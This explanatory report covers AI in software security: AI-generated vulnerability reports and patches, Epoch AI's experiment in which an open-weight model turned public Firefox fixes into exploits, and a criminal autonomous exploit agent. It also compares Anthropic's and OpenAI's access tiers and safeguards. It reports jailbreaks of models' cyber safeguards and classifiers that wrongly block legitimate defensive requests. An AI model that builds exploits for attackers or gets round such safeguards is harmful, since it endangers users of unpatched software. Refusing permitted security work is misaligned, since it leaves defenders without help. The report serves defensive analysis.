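In April, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It later added $35 million in credits through its Defender Advantage Fund, and it supports two joint efforts to fix vulnerabilities, Akrites and Gold Eagle. The credits pay for the use of Claude, which can help software projects check reports or draft patches, but not for volunteers' time to review those patches. Anthropic itself says that human work is the bottleneck.

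The outside firms help more directly because they remove false alarms and duplicates before a maintainer sees them. But of the 5,087 reports maintainers had received by November, 3,225 (63%) came directly from Anthropic without that check. Anthropic also works with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers assess reports.

OSS Scanner moves the assessment to the maintainers, but only if they ask for it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Members can pause the reports and tell Anthropic how to rate severity and what kinds of patches they would find useful. The 90-day deadline does not apply to unreviewed findings.

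### Whether generated patches save maintainers work

Many of the reports to curl came with a suggested patch. Stenberg found a few of these almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the long report and write the fix. In the report that was completely wrong, Anthropic's model had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability the report described. By November 18, eleven of the bugs in the 45 reports were still open.

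Other maintainers have had better experiences. Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, says that the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman was sceptical at first but later called some AI-generated patches "pretty good". This praise is second-hand, and the Linux Foundation is one of Anthropic's partners. Many of the companies in Glasswing also use Mythos Preview to write patches. This is easier for them than for volunteers because they know their own code and pay people to review the changes.

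For curl, even good patches would save only a little time. In Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, a set of slides from October, assessing a report takes hours to days, while the fix is usually quick once someone has confirmed the problem. Suppose that assessment takes eight hours, writing a fix takes two, and checking a supplied patch takes half an hour:

```
No patch:    8 + 2        = 10 hours
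Good patch:  8 + 0.5      = 8.5 hours
Bad patch:   8 + 0.5 + 2  = 10.5 hours
```

With these invented numbers, supplying patches saves time overall if more than a quarter of them are good. But even if all of them were good, the maintainer would save only 15%. The example also assumes that the maintainer recognises bad patches, which is often difficult, as the cases above show.

A patch could save much more time on a serious flaw whose fix takes days to design. But judging by the 1Password experiment, models seem more likely to get these fixes wrong. Maintainers would have to check such patches very carefully, which could easily use up the time saved.

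Patches add to maintainers' work when the people submitting them don't understand them. In October, curl limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time after a steep rise in changes made with AI. Stenberg suspects that some contributors submit whatever their agent produced, including its long explanation, because they can't explain the change themselves.

Reliable proof of a flaw may be more useful to a maintainer than a patch. Arapov says that a working exploit is "basically job done" for the engineer, who can verify the report at once. But an exploit doesn't show whether the flaw could affect real users, which was the main question with most of the reports to curl. Filtering reports more strictly before sending them would save the project more time than better patches would. Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider its place in the programme if the findings remain this trivial.

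## Epoch AI's Firefox experiment: exploits built from fixes that users do not yet have

An attacker can read a published fix as easily as a maintainer can. The root-cause fix to the photo program adds a line to `load` that compares the length field with the data in the buffer. Anyone who sees this line can guess that older versions skip the comparison, and that a file with a false length will probably cause trouble. For a typical flaw in Shi and colleagues' collection, an attacker can study seven changed lines instead of searching about 613,000. A test that the maintainers publish with the fix can help even more, because a good test for this flaw contains a harmful file.

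Many open-source projects still publish a fix well before they release it, which helps them catch bad patches. Their developers share one public copy of the code, automated systems build and test it on many kinds of machine, and volunteers try early versions. Mozilla also publishes Firefox's security fixes before release. It describes them as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaw (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). This hides the flaw only from attackers who don't study the code itself, and an AI model can study every change.

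For such a project, the patch gap has two parts. The first is the time until a release includes the fix, and the second is the time until users install that release. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published an experiment on the first part.

### Attacks on six Firefox versions

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks it first among open-weight models for cyber skills, level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

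For each Firefox version, the model received the browser, a few simple tools and the public information available up to release day. According to Cornelißen, the researchers told it to look for fixes that were not yet in the released version and gave it no further help. The model worked out which changes concerned security and chose which flaws to attack. It had up to 48 hours to produce a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the page loaded.

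GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. These results are counted per version rather than per attempt, so they don't show how often a single run would work. An attacker could use a page containing such an exploit to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites.

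Six versions in 40 days is about one a week. These attacks worked even though Mozilla had already shortened the wait for a release by moving Firefox to a faster cycle in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*).

Models have quickly improved at building exploits. Anthropic earlier ran Claude Opus 4.6 several hundred times on Firefox flaws and got only two exploits, both of which worked only in its test environment. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes much better results for Mythos Preview on "N-days", flaws that already have a public fix.

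| Model | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exploit Firefox flaws | 2 exploits in several hundred runs, for about $4,000 in all |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Exploit flaws from 18 Firefox patches | 8 exploits |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Exploit flaws from 21 Windows kernel patches, without source code | 8 exploits |
| GLM 5.3 | Attack six Firefox versions, using any fix not yet released | All 6 versions, for about $1,000 each |
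| GLM 5.3 | Attack Chrome in a similar way | No exploits, after spending about $100,000 |

The table doesn't show that GLM 5.3 is better than Mythos Preview, because the tasks differ. GLM 5.3 could pick whichever fixes looked most promising, and it had plenty to choose from. Firefox 159, the release that followed the six in the experiment, contained 167 security patches, according to Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. If each of 167 fixes had the same independent chance of leading to a usable exploit, the chance of finding at least one would be:

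```
chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − chance for each fix)^167

1 in 1,000 for each fix:    15%
1 in 100 for each fix:      81%
1 in 20 for each fix:       more than 99.9%
```

Real fixes are not independent, and some of the 167 may not have been public before the release. Still, a model that rarely succeeds on any given fix could build an exploit for nearly every release. AI therefore helps attackers indirectly when defenders use it to find more flaws, because attackers then have more published fixes to study for each release.

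### Limits of the experiment

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, or about $17,000 for each of six versions, which included running early tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also have to do some of this work, but not repeat it for every release.

All the attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second flaw that was not public. A modern browser has several layers of defence, and Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that many browser flaws are dangerous only in combination with others. The experiment therefore shows that a published fix can supply the missing part of an attack, but not that it is enough on its own to break into an up-to-date browser. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October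 27, so similar attacks should now be harder.

The failure on Chrome suggests that the result doesn't carry over to every browser. Ament and colleagues consider the failure only weak evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

Epoch attacked only its own test machines. As Anthropic points out, real attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which take time and money.

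No provider of GLM 5.3 refused the work, although Epoch's researchers had presented it as a security exercise. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic researchers got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, but Epoch's experience is consistent with this result. Holding back other models won't stop attackers from using GLM 5.3.

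### A tool that turns patches into attacks

On November 16, Google reported that criminals had automated this process. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' growing use of AI agents that work together. One such system, which the investigators called exploit_agent, compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. It works out what the patch reveals, writes an exploit and runs it, with no person involved. Two months earlier, Google's group had said it had not seen a fully autonomous system used against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

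The investigators found the tool on an exposed server, along with data taken from victims. Most of the targets seem to have been French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

Exploit_agent starts when a vendor announces a patch, so it mainly threatens people who haven't installed an available update. Epoch's experiment dealt with people who had no update to install yet. Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to exploit patched flaws than unknown ones, because a patch gives a model much less code to search.

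It's hard to tell how well the tool works. Neither Otto nor Riley gives the number of successful exploits or the time from patch to attack. The stolen data shows that the operators broke into some systems, but the same server held scripts for guessing passwords, which may account for some of the break-ins. Google found that such tools leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect for now.

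AI-written exploits are still uneven in quality, as two other cases show. After the PHP project patched two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them. But security researchers used language models to build working exploits for two flaws in PaperCut's print servers within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign hit hundreds of organisations with exploits that also seem to have been written by AI.

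### What a time to exploit of minus seven days means

Mandiant's average time to exploit, which Czarniak gives as minus seven days, seems to make the patch gap unimportant, since attackers who strike before the patch don't need it to find the flaw. But the average covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and it can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch. In this invented example, attackers used four flaws:

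```
time to exploit = date of first known attack − date of patch

Flaw A:   −60 days   (attacked before the patch)
Flaw B:    +5 days
Flaw C:   +10 days
Flaw D:   +17 days

Average:  (−60 + 5 + 10 + 17) / 4 = −7 days
```

Users who installed the patch within four days were safe from flaws B, C and D, but even immediate installation was too late for flaw A. The single figure of minus seven doesn't show what share of real flaws are like A.

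Flaws like A are zero-days, which attackers use before a patch is available. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is large, but one month is too short to establish a trend.

Some attacks counted as zero-days could come from the patch gap. If an attacker builds an exploit from a fix in Firefox's public code and uses it before the fix is released to users, anyone who measures time to exploitation from the release date will record a negative number. Publishing the fix's code later might prevent such an attack.

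### Checking a fix before it becomes public

The earlier cases showed that generated patches need more checking than they often get. Once a fix is visible, however, each extra day of checking gives attackers another day to use it. The answer is to do as much of the checking as possible before publication. Suppose a fix needs ten days of testing and most users install updates within three days of a release:

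```
Test in public:    publish on day 0, release on day 10, users updated by day 13
                   patch gap = 13 days

Test in private:   publish and release on day 10, users updated by day 13
                   patch gap = 3 days
```

Users get the fix on day 13 either way, but private testing gives attackers ten fewer days to study it. The delay is still harmful if somebody else finds the flaw in the meantime. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, secrecy helps much less and speed matters more.

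Most automatic checks, such as replaying the PoC and fuzzing around it, can run in private. Testing by volunteers with unusual computers and habits can catch changes to normal behaviour that other tests miss, but it is much harder to do in private.

Publishing an incomplete fix is worse than publishing a good one early. If the photo program's maintainers publish the symptom fix, an attacker can see that `show` now refuses lengths above 1,000 and will probably try 900. Users who install the update remain vulnerable, and the maintainers have to publish a second fix, which attackers can also study before users install it. A rushed patch can therefore leave users exposed for longer than a complete one released later.

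### Ways to shorten the gap

Projects have several ways to give attackers less time, but each has a cost.

| Remedy | What it shortens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the fix in a private branch until release | The wait between publication and release | Fewer people and machines test the fix |
| Release the fix in all affected products at once | The wait for other products to take the fix from upstream | Everyone waits for the slowest product, and more people could leak the fix |
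| Release more often | The wait for the next release | Volunteers have less time to find faults in test versions |
| Update users automatically | The wait between release and installation | Users have less control, and a bad patch spreads faster |

Private branches would do most to prevent attacks like Epoch's, and Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. This goes against the usual practice of open development, where anyone can inspect a change before it reaches users. curl has just started publishing minor flaws early so that outsiders can help check the fixes. Both policies can make sense, because secrecy matters less than outside help when a flaw is of little use to attackers, but more when a web page can trigger it. Attackers can combine flaws, though, so a project that publishes minor ones early should check that none of them completes a more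 serious attack.

For the same reason, Epoch advises projects not to fix several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. This advice is harder to follow, because somebody has to notice that the flaws can be combined, and delaying one of the fixes leaves a known flaw open.

Keeping source code private can stop attackers from studying a fix before the update is released, but users still have to install the update quickly. Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits without seeing the source, so attackers can start from the finished program once the update is out.

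Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. That is a large improvement, but it isn't fast enough on its own. If developers publish fixes evenly through the week and each goes into the next release, the share that stays public long enough for an attacker to finish an exploit is:

```
Exploit takes 48 hours:   (7 − 2) / 7    = 71%
Exploit takes 12 hours:   (7 − 0.5) / 7  = 93%
```

Even with daily releases, half the fixes would be exposed to an attacker who can build an exploit in 12 hours. More frequent releases would also give companies more updates to test before installing them. A better option may be to keep weekly releases and publish the most dangerous fixes only on release day.

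Mozilla's clearest response to the experiment was to fix the second flaw, two days before Epoch published its full report. Mozilla also restricts access to security bug reports until most users have the update, as Braun and Kerschbaumer explain. This keeps attackers from seeing the flaw's description and any PoC, but the changed code is still public, and GLM 5.3 did not need the bug reports.

Automatic updates work well for browsers, which can fetch a new version themselves. They help less with libraries, because a library's maintainers can't update the products that contain it. Releasing an update in stages makes the last users wait longer for it, so a company may want to use shorter stages for urgent security fixes.

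Maintainers could also use Epoch's method. Once the test environment exists, running an agent on the fixes planned for a Firefox release would cost about $1,000. Mozilla could then wait until release day to publish any fix that the agent turned into an exploit. A failed attack wouldn't prove that a fix is safe to publish early.

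## Public models for defenders, restricted models for partners: the release policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

Epoch used GLM 5.3 to build exploits from Firefox's fixes, and no provider of the model stopped it. Anthropic and OpenAI try to make their public models refuse such work, so a maintainer would need special access to repeat the test with one of their models. In the spring of 2026, the two companies differed on who should get that access, but their policies have since become very similar.

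### Anthropic's first policy

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it did not plan to release the model publicly. It considered the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it expected other developers to reach that level before long. Early on, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic wanted the companies behind the most important software to fix such flaws before attackers had a comparable model. It also wanted time to develop safeguards, which it planned to test first on a less capable Opus model.

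Other defenders had the public Opus models. In May, Anthropic described Claude Security, a new product for business customers that scans a company's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Open-source maintainers had by then patched 97 of the flaws reported to them through Glasswing. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to go through volunteers. The 2,100 patches show that a public model can help companies fix many flaws quickly, but not how difficult those flaws were or how many of the patches were correct.

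Anthropic also started its Cyber Verification Program that spring. Under the program, it switched off some of the safeguards on public models for security professionals whose work those safeguards blocked.

In June, Anthropic said it had chosen about 150 more organisations for Mythos Preview because a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools. The programme had only about 200 organisations, so nearly all of those defenders still had to rely on public models.

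### One model under two names

On June 9, Anthropic released a new model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5 relies on classifiers, small AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. A weaker model answers those requests instead.

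Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for such a release. Fable 5's safeguards got around the hardest part of the problem, which is telling defenders from attackers, by blocking a great deal of security work from both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless. Someone who slips past the filter will then usually reach only a harmless task. For the photo program, the categories might look like this:

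| Kind of request | Example | Fable 5's response |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Change the font of the captions | Answers |
| Probably harmless | Explain why `show` crashes on a damaged file | Sometimes blocks |
| Ambiguous | Search `load` for vulnerabilities | Blocks |
| Harmful | Build a file that steals passwords | Blocks |

Amazon researchers soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. On June 26, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

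When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the leak was minor, but others can easily check the result. The result suggests that blocking these particular tasks had protected very little.

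Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, government testers called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The classifier also made Fable 5 block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for rating such bypasses, or "jailbreaks", with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work.

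### Who can use Mythos now

In August, Anthropic began sharing Mythos 5's results more widely than the model itself. It reasoned that a customer who receives only a patch or a warning can't steer the model towards an attack. Claude Security's scans, for example, now run on Mythos. If a customer then works on the suggested fix in Claude Code, that tool uses whichever models the customer already has, so a weaker model may finish the repair. A person must approve the patch.

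This arrangement lowers the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it. For example, a dishonest customer could scan a copy of an open-source project and learn about flaws in everyone else's copy.

Anthropic kept the two names for later versions. In September, Fable 5.1 was public, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic made a larger change on October 6, opening Mythos to many more applicants through three levels of verified access, as described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Glasswing's members are moving to the highest level.

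Version 5.2 followed on November 9. The current rules come mainly from the company's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| User | What the user gets | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Any customer | Public models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Safeguards block most security work |
| Claude Enterprise customer | Scans and suggested fixes from Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security | No direct use of Mythos |
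| Defense Access | Mythos 5.2 and other models for confirming flaws, studying malware and responding to attacks | Identity check; open to individuals |
| Red Team Access | The same models for authorised test attacks and writing exploits | Organisations only; up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | The same models for test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only; up to 25 users; reviewed with the US government |

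An open-source maintainer with a passport and a paid personal plan can apply for Mythos and should hear back in about two days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions only organisations, but the help page includes individuals. Anthropic keeps participants' data to watch for misuse, with some exceptions, and forbids activities such as extortion and mass destruction of data at every level of access.

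Cost is no longer a reason to choose the public model over Mythos. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Anthropic's price for Mythos Preview.

The public model has also become less restrictive. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). According to Anthropic, the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests that now get through are legitimate work that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked.

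### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI began with wider access. Its best general-purpose model was public, and verified users could apply for Trusted Access for Cyber. In June, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) argued that strong defensive tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Daybreak is also OpenAI's name for its whole security effort, including models, the Codex Security tool and work with outside partners.

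OpenAI nevertheless kept one model back. It recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most defenders and reserved GPT-5.5-Cyber for verified users with more specialised work. The company's own tests show where the restricted model was better:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce known flaws (CyberGym) | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| Find flaws and write PoCs (SEC-bench Pro) | 63.1% | 69.8% |
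| Turn known flaws into working exploits (ExploitGym) | 25.95% | 39.5% |

The restricted model's lead is largest on exploits, which supports the decision to restrict it, because attackers want exploits most. Some of the gap may reflect refusals by GPT-5.5 rather than a lack of skill. None of the three tests measures patches.

In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general-purpose model, then GPT-5.6 Sol, without the outer filters that screen customers' requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. OpenAI tested how often each would carry out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or chaining several exploits together:

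| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because GPT-5.6 Sol's training makes it refuse such requests even when the outer filters are removed. Blue may help much more with ordinary defensive work, which this test doesn't cover.

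GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but worse at finding flaws and writing reports on them, perhaps because its reports were shorter. On a harder exploit test, GPT-5.6 Sol did best under the standard limits. Defenders gain mostly permission from Daybreak Red, along with some extra skill at particular tasks.

But the extra skill can matter. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The first made the program skip a check on the position of an item in a list, so an attacker could read or change memory beyond the list. The second let the attacker escape the area meant to contain such damage. Google fixed the first flaw, CVE-2026-15903.

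Approved users at either level must verify their identity and accept monitoring. Since September, individuals have also needed a hardware security key. Security companies can also build the models into their services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare among these partners. As with Claude Security, the partners' customers get the results but no direct access to the model.

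OpenAI now calls its trusted access scheme Daybreak Access, which has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* describes Blue as an alias for the company's flagship models, so approved customers can move to a newer model without changing their software. In September, the alias pointed to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI reports far larger results than Anthropic does for Claude Security. Between March and June, Codex Security scanned more than 30,000 codebases. People marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and the system automatically judged about 500,000 more to be fixed. Some of these findings may not have been real vulnerabilities, and an automatic judgement is weak evidence of a good repair because many bad patches pass automatic tests. The count of 70,000 is more useful, but it doesn't include how many of those fixes later failed.

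### Patch the Planet

OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet in June because many open-source projects are short of people. OpenAI cites a Linux Foundation and Harvard study of widely used projects. In 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the work begins with a conversation about what the maintainers want. Security engineers then use OpenAI's models to look for flaws, reproduce each one by hand, remove duplicates and correct the severity ratings. They write and test patches in the form the project prefers, and the maintainers decide what to merge. Two other security companies, HackerOne and Calif, help assess and disclose flaws. Participating projects also get ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for OpenAI's models.

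The first round covered 19 projects, including curl, Python and the Go programming language. It produced hundreds of reported issues and dozens of merged patches. The engineers also left behind tools that the projects can keep using. One is a fuzzing lab that they built with GPT-5.5-Cyber in under a day, which Trail of Bits thinks would normally take several weeks. Another takes old vulnerabilities from the public catalogue and searches a project for similar mistakes.

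Patch the Planet does more of the maintainers' work for them than Glasswing, where most open-source reports reached maintainers without outside review. It is also much smaller, with more than 30 projects committed in June, whereas Anthropic had scanned over 1,000. Because it puts an engineer between the model and the maintainer, it can grow only as fast as it can find engineers.

### What a head start can achieve

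The main argument for holding back a strong model is that attackers can use it faster than defenders can. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can see immediately whether it works. A defender has to fix the flaw without breaking anything, then wait for users to update. Epoch's $1,000 Firefox attacks show how quickly attackers can now work. If a company released a much stronger model to everyone at once, attackers could be using it long before most defenders had finished patching.

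A head start works only if defenders finish patching before other developers catch up. Anthropic estimated on June 2 that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail leading models by six to seven months. Counting from April, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would be due about now.

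By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. The partners may have done much better with their own software, so the head start wasn't wasted. But most of it has passed, and open-source projects still have most of their repairs to make. More people to check and merge fixes would help them more than a longer head start.

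The second argument, that safeguards were not ready, was convincing in April. It is weaker now that both companies sell filtered versions of their strongest models. It now supports only filters and identity checks, which is roughly the approach both companies have adopted.

### Flaws that weaker models can find

Holding a model back achieves little if attackers can do the same work with another one. The security company AISLE reported in April that small open-weight models could recognise some of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. AISLE sells its own AI system for finding flaws, so it gains if customers believe that the choice of model matters less than the system around it. It also gave the models the relevant pieces of code, which removed much of the difficulty, because finding one bad line in all of FFmpeg is much harder than judging that line once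 somebody has pointed to it.

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models in November to find a real flaw in six hours. On a suggestion from one of them, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, Otto looked at add-ons for the website software WordPress and chose WPIDE, a file manager with more than 40,000 installations. The flaw could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to the site. A security company confirmed the flaw within a day.

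One success doesn't show how often such attempts work, and Otto avoided heavily tested software such as Linux. But many websites run add-ons like this one, and restricting Mythos doesn't protect them from an amateur with a free model.

The strongest models find more vulnerabilities. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%, a difference of about 150. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found were missed by all the other leading models it tried, so each of the remaining bugs was found by at least one other model.

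Restricting models can keep only a minority of flaws, probably the subtler ones, out of attackers' reach for a while. For the rest, defenders are better off if they can use good public models right away.

### Who gets protected

Stenberg, of curl, complained that Glasswing had left out important projects. The complaint was fair, because a programme for about 50 organisations was bound to miss some widely used code. Anthropic has since addressed much of it. Maintainers can now apply for Mythos or ask for free scans, and curl has joined both OSS Scanner and Patch the Planet. But these offers came months after the first partners got the model, a significant delay for a programme meant to give defenders a head start.

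A deeper objection is that a private company decides who can use the restricted models to secure their software. Anthropic's test of how many people an attack could affect is sensible and probably protects more people than first come, first served would, but it favours large organisations. An attack on a small hospital's supplier might not affect 100 million people, but it could still be deadly. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the choice, because many of the chosen companies are its customers or business partners.

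Governments now help decide who gets these models. When the US government allowed Mythos 5 to return in June, selected American organisations got it first, while partners elsewhere had to wait. Shortly before that, any defender who relied on one of these models had lost access to it without warning. A company that relies on a single restricted model to patch its software should therefore keep a second model ready.

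In its April announcement, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run work like Glasswing. Such a body could publish its criteria and hear appeals. Eight months later, Anthropic still decides who gets Mythos, except at the highest level of access, where it reviews applications with the US government. OpenAI also approves its own users. It gives access to more of them, so each decision matters less, but applicants it rejects still don't get the restricted tools.

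### Safeguards that stop defenders

OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, and Anthropic accepts the same drawback to keep its safety margin. This may matter little to someone who only wants a patch, because according to Anthropic's help page, anyone can use the public models to review code and patch known flaws.

Someone who has fixed `load` in the photo program should check the patch by trying other files with false lengths to see whether any still expose memory. A classifier can't distinguish a request for those files from an attacker's. Anthropic lists validating exploits as work that may need special access, and OpenAI lists patch validation among the uses of Daybreak Blue. A defender with neither that access nor Daybreak Blue may get a patch easily but have trouble finding out whether it works.

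This is a serious drawback, since many generated patches stop the original PoC but still fail against other inputs. Defenders can partly work around it with an ordinary fuzzer, which they can run without approval or the risk of a refusal. They could also use an open-weight model, as Epoch did. Attackers can do the same, so a filter on a public model may slow down a careful maintainer more than a determined criminal.

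When Fable blocks a cybersecurity request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This is better than a refusal, but Opus 4.8 in Claude Code produced valid patches for only 57% of the tasks in PatchBench, so the user should check its work at least as carefully as Fable's.

Verified access is the best solution so far, because providers check who the defender is instead of guessing from each request. The requirements suit a company with a security department better than a volunteer, although at its lowest level of access Anthropic asks individuals for little more than proof of identity and a description of their work. Even approved users may have some requests blocked.

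### Whether fixing needs less skill than attacking

Giving most defenders a weaker model makes sense if repairing a flaw is easier than finding or exploiting it, and sometimes it clearly is. In the photo program, a model has to connect `load` with `show` to find the flaw, and an attacker has to get a password into the right part of memory to steal it. Someone who knows about both functions can fix the flaw by adding one line.

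A patch has to close every route to the vulnerability without breaking any legitimate use of the program, including dated captions that no test covers, whereas an exploit only has to work once, on one route. An attacker with a weak model can also keep trying until an exploit works. A defender can generate just as many patches, but can't tell which one is right just by running them.

The available evidence doesn't show that model strength matters less for patching flaws than for finding or exploiting them. GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 by 4 to 14 percentage points on tests of finding, reproducing and exploiting flaws. On PatchBench, the stronger model from each company beat the weaker one by 10 to 16 points. These are different models and tests, so the results don't prove that repair is harder, but they make it risky to assume that a weaker model will be good enough for patching.

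The 2,100 patches from Claude Security can't settle this either, because nobody gave Mythos Preview the same flaws. A proper test would use newly found flaws with no public fix, and give a public model and a restricted one the same diagnosis, PoC, tools and budget for each flaw. Researchers would run hidden tests on the patches, using other attacks and many harmless inputs. Maintainers would then judge the patches without knowing which model wrote them. The researchers should also record how long people spent making each patch acceptable.

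They would need to decide in advance which fixes count as simple. A reasonable definition is a change to one function, with a known root cause and a clear rule about which inputs are valid. If the public model's patches were almost as good on this group and took no more time to review, that would be strong evidence that it is enough for such work. "Almost as good" requires a fairly large test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 85% correct, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need:

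```
7.84 × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05²  =  about 680 flaws per model
```

Testing both models on the same flaws should reduce that number. PatchBench has 213 tasks and the 1Password experiment used six bugs, too few in either case to detect so small a difference reliably.

A weaker model is most likely to fall short when the fix affects several files, the mistake is far from the crash, or the right behaviour depends on a rule that isn't in the code, such as who may open a private album. It also can't fix bugs that nobody has found, and a defender using another model would not know about the one bug in six that only Mythos spotted.

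Solving that last problem doesn't require giving every defender the strongest model. Claude Security already lets customers use Mythos to find a flaw and another model to work on the repair. Anthropic could compare how many fixes customers later have to correct among those they accept straight from Mythos and those they finish using a public model. Customers would choose the harder flaws for one group or the other, so the comparison would be less reliable than a controlled test, but it would cover repairs to real products.
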